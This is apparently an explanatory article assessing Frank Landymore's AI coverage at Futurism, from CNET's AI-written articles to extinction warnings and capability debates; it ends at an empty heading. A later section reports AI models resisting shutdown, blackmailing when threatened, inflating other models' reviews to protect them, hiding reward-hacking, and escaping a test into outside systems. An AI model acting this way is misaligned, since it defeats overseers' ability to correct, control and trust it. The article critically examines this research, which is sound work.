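# Frank Landymore's AI reporting at Futurism: catastrophe warnings, AI lab controversies and "AI psychosis"

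## Who Frank Landymore is and how the Futurism stories are made

Frank Landymore is a contributing writer for Futurism, a New York news site about science and technology. Landymore writes short news stories, most of which take two to four minutes to read, on space, physics, the environment and artificial intelligence. In some of the AI stories, they relay warnings that the technology could end in catastrophe. In others, they describe a product that its makers have oversold or report harm that chatbots already do to their users. Those positions don't obviously fit together. A good part of what readers take away from the stories comes from their form, so it helps to know how Futurism makes them before asking whether the positions are compatible.

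Futurism's *About Us* page lists Landymore as a contributor, separately from the staff writers, and a May 2026 story still credits them as "Contributing Writer". In the note beside that credit, Landymore says they are particularly interested in astrophysics, the business and ethics of AI and automation, and the environment. Their Futurism author page also lists the regulation of new technologies and the "esoteric ideologies of Silicon Valley executives".

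Futurism's archive of Landymore's stories starts in summer 2022. The oldest entries are undated, but they cover events from that summer, when NASA lost contact with its CAPSTONE moon satellite and the Large Hadron Collider was starting up again after three years. Nearly all the early stories are about space and general science, including sand batteries, clouds on Mars and a study of why hungry people get angry. One is directly about AI and describes an experiment in which a robot running on a popular machine-learning model immediately began to show racist and sexist behaviour. The archive grew from 30 pages in December 2025 to 37 in June 2026, so a little under a fifth of the June total was added in those six months. It runs to at least 30 October 2026.

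### The site and its rules

Futurism grew out of an infographic on a Reddit forum and launched in 2017 with a grant from the Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism. The media company Recurrent Ventures owns the site and was still named in its footer in 2026. Futurism earns money from advertising and some commission on things readers buy through its links. The staff say they are a small team and publish without interference from the parent company. AI comes first in the site's menu, ahead of health and space, with separate pages for Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

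Futurism promises in its *Editorial Standards* that an editor handles every piece before publication and that corrections go at the top of the story. Original reporting should, as a rule, use named sources. The site also says its writers and editors "work to independently verify" claims in the reporting they cite from elsewhere, and qualify whatever they can't confirm. That is a demanding promise for a site that so often retells other people's reporting. The standards contain no rule about headlines.

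Most of Landymore's AI stories are rewrites, meaning short news stories based mainly on another outlet's report, a paper or a public post that they link to. This method is common across Futurism. One Futurism story reported that AI executives were surprised by how many people dislike their products. The central finding came from the news site Axios, whose reporter Madison Mills had heard it from executives at several frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Futurism added public remarks by the heads of Nvidia, Microsoft AI and OpenAI.

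A typical rewrite opens with a strongly worded headline and a one-line quotation or quip beneath it. The writer introduces the story in about a paragraph, links to the source, and then alternates quotations with commentary. The piece ends with the writer's own remark, often a sour one. Futurism closed a story on surveys of public unease about AI, for example, by suggesting that the technology might be at fault rather than the public's attitude to it.

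The facts in a rewrite are about as reliable as the linked source, and a reader can usually check them in a few minutes. The writer chooses the subject and adds the framing and the jokes.

### Original reporting: CNET's AI-written articles

In their best-known story, which wasn't a rewrite, Landymore reported in January 2023 that CNET, a long-established technology news site, had been publishing AI-written articles since the previous November. Coverage outside Futurism confirms the byline. Roush (2023), in *CNET is using AI to write stories*, credited Landymore by name on 12 January and quoted the piece at length, and Boing Boing (2023) did the same a day later.

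The articles, more than 70 in all, were plain explainers on personal finance with titles such as "What is Zelle and How Does It Work?" CNET published them under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers had to click on the byline to learn that the company had used "automation technology", a phrase Landymore called a euphemism for AI. CNET did not answer Landymore's questions.

Landymore's claim on the author page to have broken this story is mostly right. Gizmodo credited the finding to both Futurism and Gael Breton, an online marketer, and Landymore's own piece cited a marketer's tweet about how much traffic some of the articles drew. Other people had therefore noticed something in public view, but Landymore wrote the news story that other outlets picked up and CNET reacted to.

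CNET first changed the bylines. TheWrap's *CNET Removes the Word 'Staff' From Bylines of Dozens of AI-Generated Stories* linked the change to the Futurism article but noted that CNET had carried a disclosure all along. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, then defended the trial in a note that Roush (2023) quoted in *Why CNET is experimenting with AI to write stories*. Guglielmo preferred the term "AI assist" and presented the project as a way to help busy reporters and editors.

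That defence lasted about a week. Jon Christian, Futurism's executive editor, went through the articles and found factual errors, and CNET added a correction of more than 160 words to one of them, according to The Desk. Among other errors, CNET had confused two kinds of interest rate in an article meant to explain interest. Christian also found passages that closely matched earlier articles published elsewhere. Jeff Schatten, a professor at Washington and Lee University who studies AI-enabled misconduct, looked at examples for Futurism and judged that they "clearly" amounted to plagiarism, according to Talking Biz News.

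On 20 January CNET's leadership told staff that it was pausing the AI articles. "We didn't do it in secret," Guglielmo said on the call. "We did it quietly." *CNET pauses using AI to write stories* (Roush, 2023) relays the remarks from a report in The Verge. Guglielmo conceded most of Landymore's point, which was that an ordinary reader would never have known CNET was using AI.

CNET later said it had run 77 of the stories, about 1% of what it published in the period, using an engine it had designed internally. After the error in the first article came to light, it audited the rest and found that a small number needed substantial correction and several had minor faults, such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. In a handful, an editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed copied phrases. CNET made the disclosure visible without hovering over the byline,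 added the human editor's name to each piece, and said it would start again once it trusted the process. Engadget counted corrections on 41 of the 77 stories in *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

The original story's account of the human editors' role remains in dispute. Futurism described that role as minimal, while CNET says editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts before publication. Both could be true of different articles, though a correction rate above half doesn't suggest close editing. CNET later confirmed the main facts Landymore had reported, that AI drafted the articles and that CNET's label hid this from most readers.

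The affair also shows why bylines are the only reliable way to tell who wrote what at Futurism. The Columbia Journalism Review correctly described the whole sequence as Futurism's reporting, but Landymore wrote the opening story and Christian found the errors and the copying. A third writer, Maggie Harrison Dupré, followed up on the notices that CNET began attaching to human-written articles about AI. *After Scandal, CNET Adds Strange Disclaimer to Human-Written Articles About AI* has the same structure as Landymore's stories, with a quip under the headline ("Okay, that's weird") and a wry comment at the end. The style is therefore the site's at least as much as Landymore's.

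Dupré is a senior staff writer who covers AI's effects on media and the internet, and she wrote Futurism's main stories on chatbots and delusions. Victor Tangermann has worked at the site since 2017, as a writer and increasingly as an editor, and also covers generative AI. So does Joe Wilkins, who has reported on protest against it. Landymore and these three colleagues often cover the same events in similar prose.

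### A rewrite: Paul Graham and the AI-written emails

Landymore's stories more usually start from something already public. On 30 May 2026, for example, *Tech CEOs Have a Problem* (Landymore, 2026) covered posts by Paul Graham, who cofounded the startup accelerator Y Combinator and is influential among founders. The headline continues, "Even Their Closest Allies Now See AI as a Sign of Laziness and Dishonesty".

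Graham had been complaining about email. Willison (2026) copied out the posts on 26 May, so they can be compared with the headline. Graham wrote that many founders now send messages in a "hard-hitting journalistic style" that no founder used before, which shows that AI wrote them. Graham had never knowingly finished reading an email signed by a human but written by AI, and added that "It feels like being lied to". Graham thought less of people who sent such emails, because they either couldn't write well unaided or felt they couldn't, and were trying to trick the reader. Graham also wrote that any teenager can get AI to write things.

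"Dishonesty" is a fair summary of that, but Graham doesn't accuse anyone of laziness. The closest he comes is his remark about people who can't write unaided, which criticizes their ability or confidence rather than their effort. The Decoder's *AI-written founder emails feel like being lied to* covered the same posts and attributes the word "lazy" to Bingjie Liu, who led an Ohio State University study of how 208 participants reacted to AI-written messages. The study gives some support to the idea that AI use looks lazy. Futurism attributes that idea to Graham in the summary line it supplies to search engines and social media, where he "says he finds AI usage a sign of laziness and dishonesty".

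The headline also refers to "AI" without qualification, although Graham objected to one use of it, an email passed off as the signer's own. It uses the plural "closest allies" for one investor.

The text below the headline is better. Landymore quotes Graham accurately and at length, then includes facts that count against the headline. A month earlier, Graham had called AI the "biggest opportunity for would-be startup founders". When people saw a contradiction, Graham answered that founders are supposed to use AI, "but in the right way". A reader who gets that far knows that Graham has not turned against AI. Landymore still writes that Graham has "turned heel", a wrestling term for a hero who becomes a villain, and suggests that tech CEOs may be too busy taking "obsequious advice from a chatbot" to notice the warning.

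In the last third of the story, Landymore argues that language models produce writing, whether prose or code, so if people shouldn't use them to write whole emails, essays or pitches, the acceptable uses must be subtler and therefore "niche", and investors have not put hundreds of billions of dollars into a niche. Graham left "the right way" undefined, so it's fair to ask what the acceptable uses are. But it doesn't follow that they are niche. Graham was bothered by a personal message that its signer hadn't written, and that objection hardly applies to code, which Landymore includes in what these models produce. Landymore ends with an unnamed commenter's observation that people who favour AI don't like receiving its work.

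The link to Graham's post still has the address of a Business Insider article about the same emails attached, so Landymore probably found the post through that article. Landymore does not mention Business Insider but does link to the post itself, which is more useful to anyone who wants to check the quotations.

### Headlines and reliability

The earliest stories in Landymore's archive, published well before most of the AI stories, already show gaps between headline and content. One early Futurism headline is "Space Travel Will Absolutely Gut the Environment, Scientists Warn", but according to its summary, the damage from more frequent launches "may no longer be as negligible as once believed". Another headline has scientists predicting that the solar system "could collapse" if a star flew too close, while its summary describes simulations in which a small shift in Neptune's orbit could disrupt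 the orbits of other planets.

Scientists have criticised the outlet for the same thing. In *Futurism story on Great Barrier Reef compromised by sensational headline*, a reviewer for the fact-checking group Science Feedback found that almost all of the story's content was correct, but that its headline was wrong and unsupported by the two scientists quoted. This is one story, and it isn't about AI, but it closely resembles the Graham piece, where the headline also overstated a sound article.

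The outside evidence on factual accuracy is thinner and more favourable. Van Zandt (2019), in *Daily Source Bias Check*, rated Futurism a pro-science source that relied on credible outlets and papers and had not failed a fact check. The rating predates Landymore's first story there by three years, so it covers only the site's earlier work. In November 2023, Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had run AI-generated articles under the names of authors who did not exist. In the Associated Press account in PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors* (2023), the magazine said it was firing the company that had supplied the articles, but denied that an AI tool had written them.

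Futurism's correction policy covers wrong facts and figures, and anything known at the time that a story presents incorrectly. The policy doesn't mention exaggerated headlines, though they could arguably fall under the last category. It is also unclear who writes Futurism's headlines. At many news outlets editors write them, and the bylined writer is responsible only for the text. Landymore may not have chosen the word "laziness", but certainly made the jump from emails to "niche".

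## AI as a danger: expert warnings, conduct of the labs and protest

Landymore's stories about AI as a danger cover two fears. One is that AI systems will escape human control and kill people or push them aside. The other is that the systems will obey a few rich executives, employers and police forces. These fears call for different remedies, and addressing one can make the other worse. For example, if engineers learned to make AI do exactly what its owner wants, they would reduce the danger of runaway machines but might increase the owner's power to harm people.

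More of the stories that certainly carry Landymore's byline are about the owners of AI than about AI escaping human control. But these are only a handful of stories from a long archive and may not be typical of it.

### Hinton, Bengio and the loss of control

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and has since become the best-known scientist warning about it. Landymore (2026) reported a new warning from him on 22 October 2026, in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious*. The headline ends with a quotation from Hinton, "We're Toast", but according to the story's summary line, he says that people need to get on AI's side now or humankind is "toast". The headline leaves out that condition, and so overstates its source in a similar way to the Paul Graham headline.

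The headline also combines two independent claims, one about AI consciousness and one about danger. Whether AI is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, matters greatly for how people ought to treat it, and researchers disagree about it. The case for danger requires only a capable system with the wrong goals, just as a chess program can beat its opponent without feeling anything. The two claims may appear together because Hinton talks about AI systems as beings. In June, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his view that these new beings will soon be much smarter than people. The advice to get on AI's side makes more sense if AI is conscious.

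Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes one route to catastrophe. An AI helps build more powerful versions of itself, a process called recursive self-improvement, before people can understand the results. If the AI's goals also differ from people's, they may have little chance to monitor or contain it before it acts against them.

Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor and another of the field's "godfathers", worries that the goals might differ because companies racing for dominance could create machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). A machine with such a goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, whatever else its makers built it to do.

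Futurism made Bengio's warning stronger in *Godfather of AI Says We’re Barreling Straight Toward Human Extinction*, a story with no known connection to Landymore. Its picture caption attributes to Bengio the claim that building machines smarter than people "will ultimately lead to the end of humanity". The story quotes him saying something milder, that doing so is "like creating a competitor to humanity that is smarter than us". Such a competitor might well win, but it isn't certain to. The story also mentions that Bengio recently founded LawZero, a nonprofit to develop safe AI models, which would be an odd project if he thought extinction was the only possible outcome.

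### Departures from OpenAI

Much of the public criticism of the labs comes from former employees, most of them from OpenAI. Futurism has covered this criticism closely, but the confirmed bylines belong to Landymore's colleagues. A few searches by byline found no Landymore story on the subject, though he may have written one.

The trouble became public in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Press reports added that some members thought the company was neglecting safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist and a board member, had apparently been thinking about disaster for some time. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”*, retold an account of Sutskever discussing a shelter with coworkers.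 (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work.) Sutskever assured them that getting into the bunker would be "optional". People close to Sutskever told the story to the journalist Karen Hao. It is decent evidence that he took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

Resignations followed in 2024. William Saunders, who quit after three years at OpenAI, had worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. He told a podcast that he hadn't wanted to end up working for "the Titanic of AI", a line that Tangermann used as the subheading of *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were left by late August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also quit, didn't think anyone had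 coordinated the exits and described "people sort of individually giving up". Over the same months, OpenAI hired a finance chief and a chief product officer.

OpenAI's loss of nearly half of a specialist group is more informative than any single resignation letter, because it is hard to attribute to a few personal grievances. But it doesn't show whether the company's products became less safe as a result.

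Rosie Campbell also left OpenAI after almost three and a half years, telling colleagues in a farewell note that she could pursue safe AGI more effectively from outside. She mentioned Miles Brundage's departure and the closure of the AGI Readiness team, and said that shifts over the past year had unsettled her. Futurism conceded that it was unclear which changes she meant, but noted that the timing matched the failed attempt to remove Altman. Futurism read too much into her note, since matching timing is weak evidence, particularly when she had named two more recent events herself.

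David Robinson, the latest prominent employee to leave OpenAI, had led the writing of the safety reports that the company publishes with its products. He quit because the company's "culture is broken", according to Milmo (2026) in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*. He says a culture built around rapid development makes failures more likely, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

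The nuclear comparison makes the complaint more specific. Software companies usually release a product, see what breaks and fix it, which works well when the failures are small. Nobody runs a reactor that way, because a single failure can be disastrous. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI failures will stay small enough to learn from. People who expect that will find Robinson's remedy slow and expensive, while others will think it should already be law.

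### Jacob Coxon and the extinction debate

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, a few weeks before Robinson left, had a much larger effect. Coxon had joined from OpenAI earlier that year because he believed Anthropic would be more careful. Futurism covered his resignation the next day in Tangermann's *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (2026).

Coxon's resignation post is public, and Revkin (2026) reproduced it in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, so readers can compare it with Futurism's coverage. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". The text of Tangermann's article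 reports this accurately, but the headline presents only Anthropic as threatening humankind.

The story also includes two separate forecasts from Coxon. He told The Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027, and he wrote in his post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The second forecast reports other people's beliefs, which colleagues were in a position to confirm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI act as intended), replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon added that executives tone down their language for the press and sound more afraid in private.

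Critics replied that the post contained nothing new. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, since he disclosed no private information or specific wrongdoing. Another critic feared that such generalities would frighten the public and produce "terrible policy". Fortune itself complained that Coxon doesn't tell ordinary people what to do. He addresses other researchers and asks whether they want to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

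Krietzberg is right about the post, but the objection is narrower than it seems, because whistleblowing exposes a breach of the rules and Coxon's complaint is that the labs' ordinary, openly stated business is reckless. Hubinger's reply supports Coxon on what insiders believe, but it doesn't show that they are right, and people who work on a technology every day may well overrate its power. At least one concrete event bears on the dispute. Earlier in 2026, as Tangermann recalls, OpenAI admitted that some of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

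The post brought a far larger audience to an argument that had mostly stayed inside the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, often at 10% or 20% and sometimes much higher. Such an estimate is called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". In early October another expert gave a "50% chance we all die", and Milmo's headline included both that figure and Robinson's exit.

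These figures are personal judgements, so the gap between 20% and 50% isn't a disagreement about data. There is no scientific way to work out the odds, as Axios notes, because there are no past cases to count. For the same reason, nobody can show that the risk is negligible. Even the lower figures would be intolerable in aviation or medicine. Altman, who has strong commercial reasons to sound reassuring, told Axios that models are becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

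*Aging Congress Is Completely Ill-Equipped to Regulate AI* (Landymore, 2026) came out on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. Its summary describes a Congress in "total disarray" over AI rules, with some lawmakers complaining that their colleagues don't understand the technology. The headline attributes this to age and describes Congress as completely unable to regulate AI. Complaints from some members are weak evidence for either claim, and they also show that part of Congress thinks it does understand AI. Still, a legislature that can't agree on rules is a problem for anyone worried about either danger.

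### AI in the hands of its owners

Hinton has warned about rich people using AI to replace workers as well as about superhuman beings. Landymore's stories on the owners are less often about such warnings. In several, the alarming material comes from businesspeople describing their own plans or from what companies already do.

In September 2024, Larry Ellison, cofounder of the software company Oracle, told a meeting of financial analysts that AI would soon watch people through cameras and report misconduct. He said "citizens will be on their best behavior" because they would be constantly recorded. Landymore took the remarks from Business Insider and criticized them in *Billionaire Drools That "Citizens Will Be on Their Best Behavior"* (Landymore, 2024). He calls Ellison "exorbitantly rich" and the prediction glib, and refers to "the proles — excuse us, 'citizens'", borrowing George Orwell's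 word for the masses in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Landymore makes a useful point amid the sarcasm. Security cameras and police bodycams are already everywhere, he writes, and the new step would be having AI watch every feed constantly, which authorities have so far tried only in limited experiments. Having too few people to watch the cameras leaves some privacy, which AI would remove.

The story also quotes the best case for Ellison's idea, which the headline omits. Ellison began with the police, saying that "every police officer is going to be supervised at all times" and that AI would report any problem to the "appropriate person". Many critics of police misconduct have wanted something like that. He also suggested that the technology could spare officers risky car chases. But someone has to choose who receives the reports, and a system built to supervise officers can also supervise everyone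 they meet. Landymore uses mockery instead of making that argument.

Two years later, *Bosses Deploying AI-Powered Spyware That Watches Workers Constantly* (Landymore, 2026), published on 18 October, covered surveillance in the workplace. According to its summary, employers are using custom AI tools to monitor staff, listen to what they say and grade how they deal with customers. "Spyware" usually means software installed in secret, but the summary does not allege secrecy. Open monitoring can still be oppressive, and employees can't easily refuse it.

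*AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* (Landymore, 2026), published on 25 July 2026, is a rewrite of a report by the news site 404 Media. It describes how Anthropic bought used books from resellers, cut out the pages with a hydraulic machine and scanned them. Printed books appeal to AI companies partly because of their price. ISBNdb, which runs a large database of books, also advertises them to AI companies as text that AI writing hasn't contaminated.

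Landymore presents the companies' legal case fairly. Under the first-sale doctrine, the buyer of a book may do what they like with that copy. A judge found that Anthropic's conversion of paper books into digital ones was fair use because the company wasn't distributing new copies. On that reasoning, destroying the original arguably helps the company's case, since the digital copy replaces the paper one. Landymore puns about "literally ripping off" authors' books, but he keeps the scanning separate from the pirated digital books for which Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

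The headline also claims that companies destroy the books "Even If Almost No Copies Remain". That would be a much more serious charge, because the text of a book that rare may then survive only on a private company's servers. Readers don't lose access to a work when a company shreds one of the countless cheap used copies that Landymore describes. Bulk buying doesn't establish that companies have destroyed rare books. Showing that would require identifying particular titles and estimating how many copies libraries still hold.

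Landymore's plainest statement of the fear of AI's owners is probably an August 2026 headline about the historian Jill Lepore, "Harvard Professor Warns That AI Execs Are Pushing World Toward Factory Farming of Humans". The threat in it comes from executives, though the same image could easily have come from a story about machines that enslave people.

### Protest

PauseAI and StopAI are the best-known groups that protest against the extinction risk itself. None of the Landymore stories discussed here is about either group, but these stories are a small part of the archive, and Landymore may have covered the groups in others.

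Joe Wilkins covered a protest at OpenAI's Washington office for Futurism. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that more than 30 students occupied the building's lobby for two hours on 10 August 2026, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The organizers were the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, which opposes AI. "Storming" is a strong word for a sit-in with a banner, but Wilkins did his own reporting, obtaining the police incident report and a statement from the organizers.

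The students' complaints were about politics and living conditions and had little to do with rogue machines. One sign read "OpenAI bought my Senator". Raya Gupta, a student organizer, spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that "keep getting bought by Big Tech", and described a struggle between "the people and the billionaires". Wilkins calls AI an "omni-cause" for Americans across the political spectrum, meaning that people with different grievances now blame the same companies.

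## What the systems can do: reports of deceptive models and of stalled progress

How dangerous AI is, and whether its makers have oversold it, both depend partly on how capable it is. In late 2025 Landymore published two stories, about a month apart, that are hard to reconcile on this point, and neither mentions the difficulty. One described AI working against its operators, which requires an ability to plan, at least within the test. The other described AI as only producing plausible sentences, in which case it shouldn't be able to plan at all.

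### Models that resist shutdown

*Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"* (October 2025) covers tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Landymore had apparently written about the group before. Small Wars Journal's *Advanced OpenAI Model Caught Sabotaging Code Intended to Shut It Down* (2025) credits Landymore with Futurism's May story about an earlier round of tests, in which OpenAI models were solving maths problems.

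Palisade gives a model a task, warns it that its machine may shut down before it finishes, and counts how often it interferes with the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper on how language models write about their own ending, reports that Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found resistance rates as high as 97%.

A model might resist shutdown because it misunderstood its orders, so Palisade tried stricter wording. One prompt told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance generally fell but often didn't disappear. In Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's xAI, resistance rose from 93% to 97%. OpenAI's o3 resisted 23% of the time.

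Landymore reports these figures and adds that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest OpenAI and Google models in the test, showed no meaningful resistance. But in its September paper, Palisade lists both among the models that "sometimes actively subvert a shutdown mechanism", as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models May Be Developing Their Own 'Survival Drive', Researchers Say*. Both statements can be true if the behaviour was rare in those two models or faded under the stricter wording. Either way, the phrase "top AI systems" in Futurism's headline applies mostly to Grok 4 and o3.

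The words "survival drive" are a bigger problem, because the headline presents the drive as a finding, whereas Landymore writes that models "could be" developing one and quotes Palisade admitting that it has no robust explanation. According to ScienceAlert, the team thinks a drive to complete the assigned task is more likely. If training rewards a model more for finishing tasks than for following instructions, a shutdown is an obstacle to the task, whether or not the model wants to go on existing. Landymore includes this explanation, but late in the story.

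Some of the evidence does look like self-preservation. Models resisted more when the prompt said "You will never run again". Palisade suspects that models treat the situation as fiction when they read such a dramatic sentence. Landymore, following the researchers, writes that this can't fully explain the resistance, because models also resisted when told that only their computer environment would be turned off. He doesn't mention that this result also counts against a survival drive, since nothing in that version threatened the model itself.

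Landymore concedes that such tests usually put models in unrealistic situations, but ends the story with the view of Andrea Miotti, who regards that objection as nitpicking. Miotti's group, ControlAI, campaigns on extinction risk, and Landymore does at least tell readers what the group stands for. The story doesn't mention that Palisade wrote its October update partly to answer critics who thought its earlier work was flawed. Slashdot's summary includes this.

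Landymore also mentions Anthropic's finding that leading models, including its own Claude, resorted to blackmail in a test when threatened with shutdown. Landymore calls the rate "astonishing" without giving it. Anthropic has since blamed the behaviour on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", The Next Web (2026) reports. On this account, the model was reproducing a plot that appeared many times in its training data, and articles about AI survival drives are a small part of that data. That makes the behaviour less mysterious, but a model imitating a villain can still do damage if it controls real systems.

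Later research complicates all of these explanations. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), computer scientists at two University of California campuses found that models would also protect other models from shutdown, for example by inflating their performance reviews. Neither a wish to survive nor a drive to finish one's own task obviously explains that behavior. There is now more evidence that models resist shutdown than when Landymore wrote, but there is still no agreement on why they do.

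In *OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired Spectacularly*, Landymore reports that when OpenAI penalized a model for showing an intention to cheat on coding tasks, the model kept cheating and its cheating became harder to detect. Landymore adds that the paper on this work had not yet been peer-reviewed and that OpenAI itself advises developers against such penalties.

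Landymore goes further than the study, writing that "Pathological lying is a deeply ingrained habit of LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Landymore's example is a chatbot that makes up an answer when it doesn't have one. But a false answer is a lie only if the model in some sense has the truth and conceals it, and the simpler explanation is usually that it got the answer wrong. Deception is evidence of a capable system, but Landymore also calls errors lying, so a reader could take every chatbot mistake as a sign of cunning when it is evidence of a weak system.

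In a similar Futurism story from September 2025, *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users*, Tangermann says that the company's researchers had accidentally taught a model to deceive more effectively. But the supporting quote from the researchers describes a "major failure mode" of training against deception, which is a way it can go wrong and not necessarily what happened.

### The survey behind the "dead end"

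Landymore's best-known sceptical story is probably *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*, which Best of AI's summary (2025) dates to 18 March 2025. The story covers a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling means improving models by making them larger and giving them more data and computing power.

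The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Of all respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. For instance, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% is a share of a smaller group, probably of people with a particular interest in the subject. Landymore writes as though all 475 had answered them.

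The survey doesn't fully support the headline. "Majority of AI researchers" should be a majority of those who replied. The larger leap is from "unlikely to produce AGI" to "dead end". Landymore makes this step openly, arguing that AI developers all call AGI their goal and that "it's safe to say that scaling is widely seen as a dead end". But a company can fall short of AGI and still build something very useful, or very dangerous, with the same money. A respondent could also think that scaling is necessary but that some further invention is needed too.

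Landymore has some expert support for the part about money. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organize the report, called the vast investments in scaling "misplaced" and said that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued. Other outlets took the same line. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* also used the phrase "dead end", but narrowed the question to large language models. Landymore's broader wording, "current AI approaches", is more accurate.

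The story omits a result that would have connected its subject to the warnings about danger. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) note in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that 77% of respondents to the same survey put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Many researchers evidently both doubt that AGI is near and want caution.

The report better supports the general charge that AI is oversold. Of the 36% who answered questions on hype, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality, according to the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Nearly three-quarters said hype was steering research. The chapter warns that these respondents selected themselves, and people annoyed by hype seem especially likely to answer questions about it.

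O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own, much larger survey in summer 2024, with 4,260 usable responses. They asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Hype got 5.1% and existential risk only 3%. Landymore's stories alternate between these last two concerns, but most researchers named neither as their main worry.

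The 3% includes only people who named extinction as their main worry. Others may still consider it a serious possibility, and another 4% named alignment and control, a closely related fear. Fewer than 8% of the people invited started the questionnaire. The answers are also more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

### The argument that language is not thought

*Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* reports a claim that language models cannot be intelligent in principle, whereas the AAAI respondents gave a probability. In it, Landymore summarizes an essay for The Verge by Benjamin Riley, founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance. CheeLinks' *language models have nothing to do with intelligence*, an index of links, dates the story to 28 November 2025.

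Riley draws on research into the human brain to argue that language is a tool for communicating thought. People who lose their language mostly keep their ability to think. Studies of such patients found that they could still solve maths problems, follow nonverbal instructions and understand other people's emotions. Brain scans also show different regions at work on mathematical and linguistic tasks. Since language models imitate language, Riley argues, making them bigger will improve the imitation but won't make them think.

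The patients are strong evidence that people can think without language, but they don't show that a system trained on language can't learn to think. A machine needn't divide up the work as a human brain does. The main reply is that predicting text well requires more than a sense of how sentences sound. To continue a proof correctly, for example, a model has to get the mathematics right, and training will favour whatever internal processing does that.

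Modern models also learn from more than text prediction. Landymore's story about cheating describes models that OpenAI trained on coding tasks by rewarding code that passed its tests, regardless of what the models said about it. Riley's argument is weaker against these models than against one trained only to predict text.

Landymore makes no such reply and adds two more sceptics. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's top AI scientist and another "godfather" of the field, has long held that language models will never reach general intelligence. He still expects machines to become intelligent, but through "world models" that learn about three-dimensional space from physical data. David Cropley, an engineering professor at the University of South Australia, used a mathematical formula to argue that a language model's creativity can't exceed that of an average person "under current design principles".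 He says a language model will never produce something truly original, as a skilled writer or artist sometimes does.

This is an odd piece for Landymore to have written after the "Survival Drive" story. Landymore wrote in October of the bots' "instinct to disobey orders", then in November relayed the view that such systems only imitate the communicative side of language. Under Palisade's preferred explanation, both stories could be largely true, because a system can pursue a task stubbornly without a will or a human kind of understanding, though neither headline allows for this.

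### What has happened since

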